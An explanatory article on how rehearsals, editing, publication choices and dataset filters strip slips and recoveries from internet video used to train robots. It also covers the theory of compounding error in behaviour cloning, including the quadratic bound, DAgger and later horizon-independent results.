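# Missing failures, recoveries and retries in edited internet video

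## What agents are meant to learn from internet video

Learning from internet video means training robots, game players and other software agents on recordings that people have posted online, mostly for other people to watch. In a furniture assembly video, for example, a person holds a table leg in place, puts a screw to the hole and screws it in on the first try. Suppose a robot has learned from many such videos and attempts the same step, but its screw enters at a slight angle and cross-threads. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, list cross-threading among the typical faults of robotic bolting, where the threads on one side no longer follow the same spiral as those on the other. To recover, the robot has to stop, back the screw out, straighten it and start again. The video shows none of this, either because nothing went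 wrong or because somebody cut the part where it did.

The crooked screw is a slip, a mistake within an attempt, whether or not the agent corrects it. Backing the screw out and straightening it is a recovery, the actions that lead from the state after a slip to a state from which the agent can still finish the task. Driving the screw again is a retry. If the attempt ends with the table unbuilt, it is a failure. Some slips, such as one that strips the thread, have no recovery. *Learning from Failure* (2026) sorted 37 failed robot episodes by their state when the error began, and put those in which the scene had changed too much for the robot to complete the task in a separate category.

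### Why developers turn to video

An agent's policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. Developers often train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a robot doing the task. In behaviour cloning, the network predicts an action from each recorded observation, and training adjusts it to bring the prediction closer to what the demonstrator did. Formally, the goal is to find the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of an observation o and the demonstrator's action a. The sum covers only recorded situations, so if no demonstrator ever faced a cross-threaded screw, the robot's behaviour in front of one depends on how the network extrapolates from straight screws.

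*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes teleoperation, the traditional source of demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task while the system records camera images and the robot's state. The recordings fit the robot's body because they come from it. But each one requires a robot and an operator, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of them end up useful for training.

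Recorded robot demonstrations are therefore scarce. ABC-130K, the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks, is 3,500 hours long, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) pooled selections from six families of robot datasets, some of them simulated, and reached about 10,200 hours. In an interview published by The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train language models. He also noted that eight hours of teleoperation yield eight hours of data. At that rate, ten thousand operators working eight hours every day of the year would take about thirty years to record 100,000 years of demonstrations.

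Trial and error in simulation would produce many slips, and it works well for walking but less well for handling objects. Understanding AI gives the example of hammering a nail, where a beginner may make millions of attempts without one success to learn from, and where simulators model friction poorly.

Video, by contrast, is plentiful. YouTube reports more than 20 million uploads on an average day, and the research firm Omdia estimates that the site holds 280,000 years of footage, according to Cyprus Mail's *youtube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). That is about 700,000 times the length of ABC-130K. Most of this footage presumably doesn't show assembly, but if one hour in 100,000 did, that would be about 24,500 hours.

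However, the situations in the footage differ from those the robot meets in use. Such a difference between training data and use is called a distribution shift. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lists differences in body, camera viewpoint, task and surroundings, and adds that some useful behaviours may be rare in internet video. The crooked screw is a more awkward shift because the robot caused it. The table, screw and camera may all be the same as in training, but no demonstration contains the resulting state.

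### The missing actions

Behaviour cloning needs an action for every observation. A teleoperated demonstration records the action taken after each observation, but a video records only the observations.

A common way to deal with missing action labels is to use an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action taken between successive frames. Developers train it on a smaller set of recordings that include actions, then use it to label the rest. OpenAI's Video PreTraining did this for the game Minecraft, where the human player and the agent share the same controls. McCarthy and colleagues doubt that the method will extend to most internet video, because it needs either a close match between the people filmed and the agent or some extra mechanism to account for the difference. A looser variant learns its own code for the change between frames, called a "latent action", instead of identifying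 the robot's actions. This needs no action labels, but the code can include every visual change in the scene, even those the person did not cause.

The other common way is hand tracking. Software estimates the pose of the person's hand in each frame, and a step called retargeting converts the movement into one the robot can make. *HuRo* (2026) applied this to five collections of human video and produced more than 630,000 robot-style episodes. Quality is hard to achieve because internet video comes without depth or 3D hand positions. *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) describes the conversion as heavy preprocessing with a high failure rate. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) compared two sets of hand labels for the same videos and found that poses triangulated from several views helped robots far more than poses estimated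 from a single view, which is all a typical online clip offers.

The choice of label can determine whether the video helps. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) held the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video and how it was labelled. Without human video, the robot succeeded in 55% of trials, averaged over three tasks. With 5,000 hours of human video, it succeeded in 85% using the study's own latent actions as labels and 55% using hand-motion labels. At 3,000 hours the rates were 80% and 75%, so the later drop with hand-motion labels may be partly due to chance. Each task had 20 trials, and success on one task, which involved a cup, fell from 100% to 40% as the amount of video with hand-motion labels increased.

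Neither method recovers what the hand felt. The start-up Skild AI, which trains robots on human video, acknowledges in El Español's *Robots que aprenden a hacer tareas viendo vídeos de humanos* (2026) that video shows no underlying forces and gives no tactile feedback. This matters for the crooked screw because, according to Pagliara and colleagues, several methods for detecting bolting faults rely mainly on force and torque readings. Even an unedited video of someone cross-threading a screw and then fixing it may therefore lack the signal a robot could best use to detect the mistake.

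### Four uses of video

Developers can use the same clip to teach an agent visual features, the order of the steps, a predictive model of the world, or actions to copy. Some of these uses lose more than others if the clip contains no recoveries. The ranking that follows is based on reasoning about how each use works, not on measurements. As of 2024, McCarthy and colleagues knew of no study that comprehensively compared even the various ways of representing actions.

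Visual features depend least on footage of recoveries. Developers use the video to train a network that turns frames into a compact description in which the screw, the hole and the angle between them stand out. They then train a policy on top of that description with robot data. Footage without mistakes is nearly good enough for this, because a screw passes through many angles on its way to the hole before it sits straight. The network therefore sees plenty of tilted screws, though perhaps few that are tilted and already half driven in. However, visual features alone may not help much. In *HuRo*, pretraining on retargeted actions did substantially better than transferring only the visual part.

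Agents are also meant to learn the order of steps. *IKEA Manuals at Work* (2024) aligned 98 internet assembly videos with 36 furniture manuals, and *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) built a test from that material. Step 3 may show a leg beside the seat, and step 4 the same leg screwed into place. An agent can learn from this that the leg goes on before the piece is turned over. A single crooked screw doesn't change the plan and has to be handled by the robot's lower-level control. Recoveries matter to the plan when a mistake changes it, for instance when a panel is in backwards and three later parts must come off again.

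The labels can also hide recoveries that the footage does contain. *Aligning Step-by-Step Instructional Diagrams to Video Demonstrations* (2023) collected 1,005 YouTube videos of IKEA assembly, about 183 hours in total, and annotators matched about 114 of those hours to steps in the manuals. A manual has no step for removing a misplaced screw, so footage of someone doing this would either be labeled as part of the surrounding step or be left in the roughly 69 hours that match no step.

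A world model predicts what will happen next, often as video, given an action. To predict what follows a bad move, it needs footage of mistakes and their consequences. It also needs footage of recoveries if it will be used to plan them. Ye and colleagues point out that video without action labels can teach a model how the world typically changes, but not which action causes a given change. This limit applies to unedited video too.

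How much a world model needs recoveries in its training video depends largely on how developers use its forecasts. According to Dr. Web's *Lernen KI-Roboter jetzt von YouTube?*, the company Rhoda AI trains a model on hundreds of millions of public videos, has it predict the next physical state as video, and turns that prediction into robot motion every few hundred milliseconds. The company presents this loop as constant self-correction. Frequent prediction does let the robot react to a crooked screw. But the model will tend to forecast what people in videos usually do next, and if they never back a screw out, it has little basis for predicting that step. Used this way, the world model acts as a policy and has most of a policy's dependence on recoveries.

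Missing recoveries matter most when an agent learns actions by copying them, because it can copy only what was recorded. Newer systems can copy from very little footage. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) names Dyna-2, GEN-1.5 and Skild S1 as models pretrained on human video whose developers report that they adapt to a new task from demonstrations supplied at the time of use. If the only demonstration is a single clip that shows no mistakes, the model can know how to free a crooked screw only from other training.

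### Three claims in one argument

The worry about edited video tends to combine three separate claims. Within a few paragraphs, Ye and colleagues, writing about robot datasets in general, observe that these datasets are heavily skewed towards success, warn that policies trained on them get little supervision on how to recover, and call for large collections of failures and recoveries. They may be right on all three points, but any one could be wrong even if the others are right, so each needs its own evidence.

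The selection claim is that slips and recoveries are rarer in the footage than in the activity it records. Testing it requires comparing what happened in front of the camera with what reached the training set. Slips are common in ordinary work. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study in which 67.6% of participants made a mistake while tightening five bolts by hand with a calibrated torque wrench. Those mistakes included tightening the bolts in the wrong order and failing to update the torque setting. A viewer might never notice such mistakes, so some could remain even in heavily edited video and be mistaken for correct technique.

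According to the compounding claim, an agent that has not learned recoveries turns one slip into several, because each error takes it further from the situations it knows. The mathematics of compounding error describes when to expect this. To establish it for a given agent, one would want to compare what two versions do after the same slip, when the versions differ only in whether their training data contained recoveries.

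A robot can get stuck for reasons other than never having watched anyone recover. In *HexaShell* (2026), a robot controlled by a coding agent had to fasten three nuts onto upright bolts. It turned one nut 16 times, 1,590 degrees clockwise and 1,760 degrees back, and never got it down the thread. The coding agent had not learned the task from video. It failed because it lacked a skill for turning clockwise while pressing down. By contrast, Dutchcowboys' *Kan een robot goed functioneren als hij alleen filmpjes heeft gekeken?* relays Dyna Robotics' claim that its model, after a million hours of human video, solved problems by itself while cutting vegetables and clearing a worktop, where other robots needed human help. This is only weak evidence against the compounding claim, because it comes from the company and does not identify the footage as edited internet video.

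The remedy claim is that adding recoveries to the training data makes the agent better at recovering from its mistakes. A fair test compares adding recoveries with adding the same amount of ordinary demonstrations, since more data of any kind may help. The claim could be true even if internet video were perfectly representative, and the other two claims could be true without it. For example, a person frees a crooked screw using their fingertips and a feel for resistance, and a two-fingered gripper may be unable to do this however often the training data show it.

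Recoveries also don't have to come from video. Skild AI reports adding less than an hour of robot data to the human footage, and Rhoda AI reports adding about ten hours for each new task. If an operator fumbles a few screws during those hours and corrects the mistakes, the data will include recoveries recorded with the robot's own body and sensors. The gaps in the YouTube footage may then matter much less than the selection claim alone would suggest.

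## How mistakes disappear before a video becomes training data

Suppose the person in the furniture video did cross-thread a screw. That mistake can be lost at five stages before an agent learns from the footage. The video's maker may rehearse the step or film it again, cut the mistake while editing, or decide not to publish the video. If the video is published, the platform may rank it too low for many people to find, and researchers may filter it out when they build a dataset. There is direct evidence that retakes, cuts and dataset filters remove material, but the case for unpublished videos and ranking rests on little more than a plausible explanation and what a few creators believe.

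### Rehearsals and retakes

Drosos, Sarkar and Gordon (2024), in *My toxic trait is thinking I'll remember this*, interviewed eight people who publish Excel tutorials on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram. One of them practised the features before recording, and said that a video sometimes takes several attempts because of simple mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong tab. Such a mistake can sometimes stay in a long YouTube video, but a short clip has no room for it.

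Another creator goes further. After misspelling something in a formula, they have to return the workbook to its earlier state and "make it look as if there were no interruptions". Otherwise the spreadsheet would no longer match what viewers saw a moment before. The two recordings, once joined, look like a single faultless attempt, and little in the video shows a viewer or a model that anything went wrong.

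Mistakes are easy to hide in a software tutorial because the user can undo most actions. A carpenter who strips a thread has to start again with a new part or leave the damage visible. Software tutorials may therefore hide mistakes more thoroughly than woodworking videos, but this is a guess based on how the two kinds of work differ.

Drosos and colleagues interviewed eight creators, which is enough to show that these practices exist but not how common they are. They recruited the creators through a network run by a global technology firm. The creators had an average of more than 790,000 followers, so they probably polish their videos more than the typical uploader. They were also recalling past work, so their accounts may be affected by hindsight bias. Nobody counted how many mistakes occurred during recording and how many reached the published video. Habits differ even within this small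 group, with one creator recording without a plan and editing afterwards.

### From raw footage to final cut

Editing can remove unwanted footage that remains after retakes. Some of the eight creators cut out the pauses that occur while Excel runs a slow function, and one finds this laborious. Some slips probably stay in because editing takes effort, and half a second of backspacing may not be worth cutting.

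Editing can also remove the recovery but leave the mistake. Drosos and colleagues analysed 360 viewer comments on 90 Excel tutorials and found cases where a creator had fixed a mistake but edited out the fix. One viewer expected the tutorial to explain how to solve the problem. For an agent trained on the video, this may be worse than cutting both the mistake and the recovery, because success seems to follow the mistake without any correction.

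There is little sign that editors have a tradition of deliberately keeping instructive mistakes. *A Closer Look into Recent Video-based Learning Research* (Navarrete, Nehring and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews with producers of online courses who edited without any specific teaching pattern in mind and relied on anecdotes and folk wisdom. This is only indirect evidence about how furniture tutorials are edited, because the review covers academic learning and excludes everyday instructions such as cooking videos.

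Ratios of raw to finished footage have been measured for other kinds of video. *TIMELINE-BENCH* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) uses 56 editing jobs to test whether AI agents can turn raw material into a finished video. The jobs come from EditStock and Cinestudy, which offer practice projects for editors, and from a professional agency. The agency supplied commercials and short portrait-format clips in a category called UGC (usually short for user-generated content).

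| Collection | Jobs | Raw footage (median) | Finished video (median) | Ratio of raw to finished (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditStock | 11 | 69.5 min | 67 s | 57.3 |
| Cinestudy | 15 | 27.0 min | 111 s | 14.6 |
| Commercials | 15 | 9.6 min | 63 s | 8.9 |
| UGC | 15 | 5.7 min | 39 s | 8.4 |
| All | 56 | 12.4 min | 60 s | 12.0 |

The raw footage is a median of twelve times as long as the finished video, excluding one job that consists mostly of photographs. In an extreme case, the editor has to turn about four hours of footage into a sixty-second commercial. The unused footage may still be used for training, since there is a market for it, but it doesn't appear in the published video.

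These ratios don't measure what share of slips survive editing, because raw footage also includes second camera angles, unneeded interview answers and good takes rejected for slightly better ones. A crew that films a faultless scene twelve times and keeps one take has a ratio of 12 but has cut no slips. If a tutorial maker deletes ten seconds of fumbling from a ten-minute recording, the ratio is barely above 1, though every slip may be gone. The jobs are also mostly films, advertisements and portraits of people or places, so they are weak evidence of how much a tutorial maker throws away.

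The benchmark is evidence of what editors consider normal. Thirty of its 56 jobs require choosing among takes. When one AI agent left crew talk in its edit, a professional editor objected to hearing "Action!". An automatic test also fails any video with more than five seconds of continuous silence. A video that kept six silent seconds of someone working out why a screw is stuck would fail, unless the editor added music.

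AI agents may make such cuts easier. The best agent that Gupta and colleagues tested completed only 15 of the 56 jobs to the required standard, but repeated footage and outtakes contributed to only 1% to 7% of editors' rejections of the top agents' work. An agent that operated the editing program by mouse and keyboard did worse, leaving clapperboards, crew talk or retakes in 18.5% of its rejected edits. Editors now leave some small slips in because cutting them is tedious. If the better agents take over routine editing, fewer of those slips will remain.

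### What each kind of edit destroys

Deleting a failed attempt from a video also deletes the states it led to. If the maker films the step again and uses only the second take, no frame shows the screw half-driven at an angle, so behaviour cloning has no example of what to do from that position.

A jump cut breaks the link between an action and its effect. Suppose the last frame before the cut shows a tilted screw and the next frame shows a straight one. The person spent several seconds backing the screw out and lining it up again, but an inverse dynamics model has to infer a single action between the two frames. This produces a false label, which can do more harm than a missing one. A world model trained on the same cut may learn that crooked screws sometimes straighten themselves. Software can find many abrupt cuts, but a cut between two nearly identical frames, as with the restored workbook,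 is much harder to detect.

A time-lapse hides hesitation. At eight times normal speed, a four-second pause lasts half a second, and a careful movement looks confident. A time-lapse also distorts the speed of movement, which can help to identify slips. In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) trained a network only to recognise which of four frame rates a clip was playing at, then used its features to sort short stretches of video into intended action, unintended action and the transition between the two. Accuracy was 53.4%, a modest gain over the 48.2% achieved without this training, where chance was 33.3%.

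Preparation off camera hides the conditions a step depends on. One Excel creator had processed the data before recording, and a viewer complained that the video never mentioned the required table format. In a furniture assembly video, someone might have drilled the holes slightly deeper before filming. Hidden preparation can cause mistakes as well as conceal them, because an agent trained on the video will copy the visible steps in situations where they can't work.

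### Publication and ranking

Unpublished videos leave no trace, so this stage is hard to study. One of the Excel creators said their team might change a video, or even take it down, if viewers found a serious mistake. Some creators presumably notice such mistakes earlier and never upload the video, but how often this happens is unknown.

Choosing which videos to publish need not remove recoveries. If makers upload every recording in which the table ends up standing and delete the rest, viewers lose the failed attempts but can still watch someone free a crooked screw. This is outcome filtering, which keeps successful attempts whole, including any slips the person corrected along the way. Viewers lose those corrections too if the maker edits out the slip and its recovery to make the attempt look faultless. A collection that contains only successes can therefore include many recoveries or few,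 depending on whether the makers only filtered by outcome or also edited out corrected slips.

The evidence that ranking has an effect comes from creators' impressions. One creator told Drosos and colleagues that they leave out alternative keyboard shortcuts because the algorithm won't promote a video that is too long. Another tried slower videos and found that some viewers would not watch them. If these impressions are right, a long recording with many mistakes will have trouble attracting viewers. But the creator who tried slower videos also believed that questions in the comments help a video in the rankings. If so, ranking could favour some videos with visible mistakes, because those mistakes attract comments.

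Ranking affects training data mainly when researchers collect videos through search results or by popularity. Drosos and colleagues gathered their sample by searching for "Excel Tutorial" and acknowledge that the platforms' search algorithms may have biased it. A random sample of all uploads would avoid this problem.

### Filters and fail compilations

Dataset builders discard part of what they download, often for technical reasons. OpenAI, for example, filtered the Minecraft footage for Video PreTraining. A builder who keeps only the parts of IKEA assembly videos that match a manual will lose any recoveries in the rest. The effect of such filters is easiest to trace in a dataset whose builders were looking for mistakes.

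Epstein and colleagues argued that existing datasets of human action lean towards success because the people in them are usually competent. Even unedited footage can therefore contain few slips. To collect more, the researchers downloaded "fail" compilations from YouTube and split them into 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours in total. For the test set and part of the training set, annotators marked when the failure starts. The resulting dataset, "Oops!", contains many slips and failures, but it can show recoveries only where the clips continue long enough afterwards.

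The median clip lasts 7.6 seconds. When Epstein and colleagues guessed that the failure starts in the middle of the clip, they were within one second of a marked start in 53.1% of cases. In a clip of median length, a failure that starts that close to the middle leaves roughly three to five seconds of video after it begins. That is enough time for a skateboarder to get up but hardly enough to try the trick again, and it is too short for anyone to back out a crooked screw and drive it in straight.

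Compilation makers choose a clip for the accident, so they have little reason to show somebody who fell into the water swimming back. Epstein and colleagues then dropped all scenes longer than 30 seconds, because these probably contained several unrelated clips. They also removed videos in which most annotators saw no failure. These may well include videos of people who trip and regain their balance, although an agent could learn from such quick recoveries.

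Later work with the same clips gives a rough idea of how they end. *Black Swan* (2024), a test of how well AI models explain surprising events, divided 1,655 of the videos into what came before the event, the event itself and what came after. The last part was the final 20% of each video, about 1.8 seconds of a median clip, and it generally showed only the outcome. That outcome could be a man lying in a flower bed, with no recovery shown, or a man back on his feet, so this finding can't be used to count the clips that lack a recovery.

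The labels do not provide a count either. Epstein and colleagues labelled intended action, unintended action and the transition from one to the other, but had no category for a return to the task. Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang (2022), in *Tragedy Plus Time*, added labels for the intended activity and the mishap to 2,100 of the videos. In training, they penalised their model unless its attention to the intended activity was centred earlier in the clip than its attention to the mishap. This suits a clip in which a man swings at a ball and falls. If he then gets up and hits the ball, the intended activity continues after the mishap, and the penalty discourages the model from attending to that part.

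"Oops!" contains many failures but probably few recoveries, and adding successful clips would not fill that gap. *Learning Goals from Failure* (2020) trained its models on "Oops!" and also evaluated them on Kinetics, a dataset with a wide range of successful actions. Training on both datasets would give a model examples of failure and success, but not necessarily of people getting from one to the other. To confirm that recoveries are rare in "Oops!", someone would have to watch a random sample of, say, 300 clips and count how often the person gets back to the task before the clip ends.

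### How selection changes the mix

Suppose that 30 of 100 attempts at a task contain a slip, and that these stages together remove 27 of those 30 but none of the clean attempts. Viewers then see slips in 3 of 73 attempts, or about 4%, instead of 30%.

If a share p of all attempts contain a slip, and a fraction s of these survive while every clean attempt survives, the share of slips among the attempts viewers see is ps / (1 − p + ps). Selection multiplies the odds of a slip by s. For example, if 30% of attempts contain a slip and a tenth of those survive, the odds fall from 30:70 to 3:70. Each further stage of selection multiplies the odds again. If each of the five stages kept every clean attempt but only half of those with a slip, 1 in 32 attempts with a slip would remain, and about 1.3% of the attempts viewers see would contain one. A stage that treats both kinds alike, such as a platform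 that buries half of all videos regardless of what they show, does not change the mix.

If a million attempts reach the internet and only 4% contain a slip, that still leaves 40,000 examples, far more than most laboratories could stage. However, the slips that survive editing are unlikely to be typical. Editors tend to keep slips that are funny or too small to be worth cutting, and to remove tedious ones, such as a two-minute struggle with a crooked screw.

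### Footage that keeps its mistakes

Some formats give creators less chance to cut out mistakes. In a live stream, the audience sees a slip as it happens, although the streamer can rehearse beforehand and publish only the highlights later. Long gameplay videos should contain many retries, because failing and trying again is part of most games. But a player who dies restarts from a clean state at the last checkpoint. Watching this teaches an agent less about recovery than watching a player escape from a bad position with little health left.

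Repair videos often start with the damage that assembly videos leave out. Someone explaining how to remove a stripped screw has to show a stripped screw and a way to get it out. So the internet may well contain the recoveries that are missing from polished assembly videos. But a repair video usually starts after the damage has occurred, so it doesn't show an agent how to notice a slip as it happens. The repairer may also have cut their own slips.

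All of this follows from how the formats work, and it would take counts to show how much each of them adds.

### How human viewers cope

People who learn from the same polished videos also get stuck at points where the video shows no trouble. In 65 of the 360 comments that Drosos and colleagues analysed, viewers reported that Excel had behaved differently than in the tutorial, for instance by returning an error. Other viewers asked what to do when they had to fix an error themselves. These comments can't be used to estimate what share of viewers get stuck, because the researchers only used videos with at least four comments about difficulties, and people who have no difficulties are less likely to comment.

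Some viewers practise what they have watched. One spent most of a day on a 50-minute video because they took notes and repeated everything on their own computer. Anyone who works like this will make their own mistakes and recover from them, or ask for help in the comments. One creator thought that seeing and doing something was the best way to learn it, and that people who don't practise forget what they saw.

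An agent that learns only by behaviour cloning has no practice phase, so it may make its first mistake when it is already in use. Developers can add practice, in simulation or on a real robot, which makes the comparison with human viewers fairer. But even a person who has never assembled furniture has spent years freeing stuck zips, jar lids and drawers before watching their first tutorial.

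## Why errors compound when recoveries are missing

An agent trained only on clean attempts will still make mistakes. The damage from a mistake depends largely on how long the agent then stays off course. A two-state model is enough to show this.

### One slip per hundred steps

Suppose that at each step of a task a robot is either on course, in a situation like those in its training data, or off course. When it is on course it slips with probability ε, and when it is off course it gets back with probability r. If p(t) is the probability that the robot is off course after step t, then

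p(t + 1) = (1 − r) p(t) + ε (1 − p(t)), with p(0) = 0.

The first term covers the case where the robot was already off course and stayed there, and the second covers the case where it has just gone off course. The sum of p(1) through p(T) is the expected number of steps the robot spends off course in a task of T steps.

If a robot has a 1% chance of slipping off course at each step and never recovers, the probability that it is off course at step t is p(t) = 1 − 0.99^t. This probability reaches 63% by step 100, and the robot spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off course. If it has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, p(t) levels off just below 5%, and the average falls to about 4.6 steps.

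| Chance of recovering, per step | Steps off course in 10 | Steps off course in 100 | Steps off course in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 37.2 | 114.3 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 14.1 | 30.7 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 4.6 | 9.3 |

Without recovery, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps triples the time off course. With a 20% chance of recovery, the time off course only doubles. Recovery hardly matters in a ten-step task, so a short test can easily miss the problem. In a long task, even a poor ability to recover helps a lot. If a robot never recovers, halving its slip rate still leaves it off course for about 21.5 of 100 steps, while keeping the original slip rate and adding a 5% chance of recovery reduces that to about 14.

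The model does not include the causes of r. A robot trained only on clean footage may still recover because its network generalises well or because the hole has a bevelled edge that guides the screw in, so r is not necessarily zero. The model also treats all off-course states alike, whereas a real robot may drift further away with every step and find it harder to return.

### Where the quadratic bound comes from

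The same argument holds without any assumption about what happens after a slip. The classic result comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it. Each step of the task carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability, averaged over the T steps, that the learner would choose a different action from the demonstrator, measured only in the states that the demonstrator visits. Over the whole task, the total penalty for behaviour cloning is at most εT² higher than the demonstrator's.

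The derivation is short if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state. Until the learner first disagrees with the demonstrator, it has taken the same actions, so it is still in states the demonstrator visits. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε(t), the error rate at that step. After that, the learner may be in a state the demonstrator never visits, and the training error does not measure how it behaves there. In the worst case, it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most T steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T times the sum of all the ε(t). Since the ε(t) average ε over T steps, their sum is εT and the bound is εT².

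With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because the total cost of a 100-step task can't exceed 100 anyway. The bound becomes informative at lower error rates. At 0.01%, it allows one extra unit of cost, and the two-state model without recovery gives about half of that.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which quadratic growth does occur. A model predicts a sequence one item at a time, with an error rate of ε as long as the previous item is correct. When it has to build on its own output, the expected number of mistakes over T items is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. For 100 items and a 1% error rate, that is about 29 mistakes, compared with one if the previous item were always correct. The two-state model gives the same formula if r equals ε, meaning that recovery happens only when a second error cancels the first.

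Still, εT² is a worst-case bound. A particular robot may do far better on a particular task, but we can't predict from the bound whether it will.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues obtain a better bound by measuring the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits, including those it reaches by mistake. If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε on these states, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the task when the expert takes over afterward, then the extra cost is at most uTε.

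To see why, suppose the learner acts for the first few steps of an attempt and the expert does the rest. Giving the learner one more step makes a difference only if the two would act differently at that step, and then it adds at most u. Going from an attempt done entirely by the expert to one done entirely by the learner takes T such changes, and the probabilities of disagreement at these steps add up to εT.

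The bound now grows with u. If the expert needs about five steps to free a crooked screw, u is about 5, and with a 1% error rate over 100 steps the bound is also about 5. This is close to the 4.6 in the two-state example, where recovery also takes five steps on average. If the slip strips the thread and ruins the table, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to εT². Training on recoveries therefore can't help much with mistakes that even an expert couldn't fix.

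The two bounds use the same letter for different error rates. It may be easy to reach 1% on the demonstrator's tidy states and hard to reach it on the mess the learner makes. To get there the learner needs to know what the expert would do in that mess, and DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a procedure for finding out:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
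2. Let the policy attempt the task and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In the early rounds the expert can control some of the steps, because a poor first policy will reach states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has an error rate, on the states it visits, close to that of the best single policy for all the collected data. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss function and unlimited attempts per round. With a small, fixed number of attempts per round, the guarantee requires on the order of T² rounds. DAgger won't produce a good policy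 if no policy of the chosen kind can fit the expert's answers.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. In the Mario game, a near-optimal planning program acted as the expert, so labels were easy to get. Human experts are slower, and Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) note in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that switching control at random between person and robot feels unnatural to the person and makes their control noisier. Later robot methods let the person step in only when needed.

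Step 3 is impossible with internet video because we can't ask the person who filmed the table what they would do about the robot's crooked screw. A recorded recovery is the closest substitute, since it also pairs an off-course state with an expert's response. But it shows a response to a human mistake, and a gripper may go wrong in ways that hands rarely do.

### When longer tasks carry no penalty

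For more than a decade, many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that behaviour cloning is inherently worse than methods like DAgger on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this doesn't follow. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same objective as the sum of log π(a | o) that developers already use. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that with high probability the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

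8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward possible in one attempt, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of steps, T. If the reward is 1 for a finished table and 0 otherwise, a table with ten times as many steps needs no more demonstrations. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T, so a task ten times as long needs ten times as many demonstrations to keep the shortfall the same, compared with a hundred times as many under the older analysis.

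Both results are correct because they start from different quantities. The older argument starts with an error rate per step, so the chance of an error somewhere in the attempt can grow with its length. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance of any disagreement in the whole attempt, and their bound depends on the number of demonstrations and the variety of policies. A longer demonstration also contains more information about the expert, and a policy that uses the same network at every step can learn from all of it. One disagreement may still ruin the rest of the attempt, but the bound limits how often that happens.

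This requires that some policy available to the learner matches the expert exactly. If even the best available policy errs at a small rate, the basic form of behaviour cloning can multiply that rate by RT, and errors compound again. A robot learning from video may well be in this position. A person who frees a screw by feel responds to something the camera doesn't record, so no policy that sees only images can match them.

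The expert also has to be consistent. If the expert acts with some randomness and each step has its own reward, learning a useful policy can take on the order of T² demonstrations, and asking the expert online doesn't avoid this in general. The number needed drops to order T if no single action changes the expected outcome by much, which is again a form of recoverability.

The theorem also assumes that the data consist of complete attempts, exactly as the expert carried them out. Edited video breaks this assumption. When a tutorial maker joins the start of one take to the end of another, the result may not be an attempt that any policy would produce, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it.

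Foster and colleagues varied the length of the task and found that the learner did not do significantly worse on longer tasks when controlling a simulated walking figure or playing the Atari game BeamRider. The expert was a neural network and the learner had the same architecture, so the learner could in principle match it perfectly. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the learner did worse on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

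They also construct cases where access to an expert helps for reasons other than length. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but correcting a wrong first action is simple. A learner with only recordings has to master the pattern, while a learner using DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the easy correction instead. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it resembles assembly, where driving every screw in straight may be harder to learn than noticing a crooked one and starting again.

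### Why continuous actions are harder

Counting disagreements makes sense when an agent chooses among a few moves in a game. A robot arm chooses angles and forces, which will practically never match the demonstrator's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a simple function that a learner can estimate to within about 1/n from n noiseless samples. The error shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the probability of an exact match remains zero. The probability of disagreement, ε in the classic bound, would then be 1, which would make the bound useless. With continuous actions, one has to ask instead how a small error grows.

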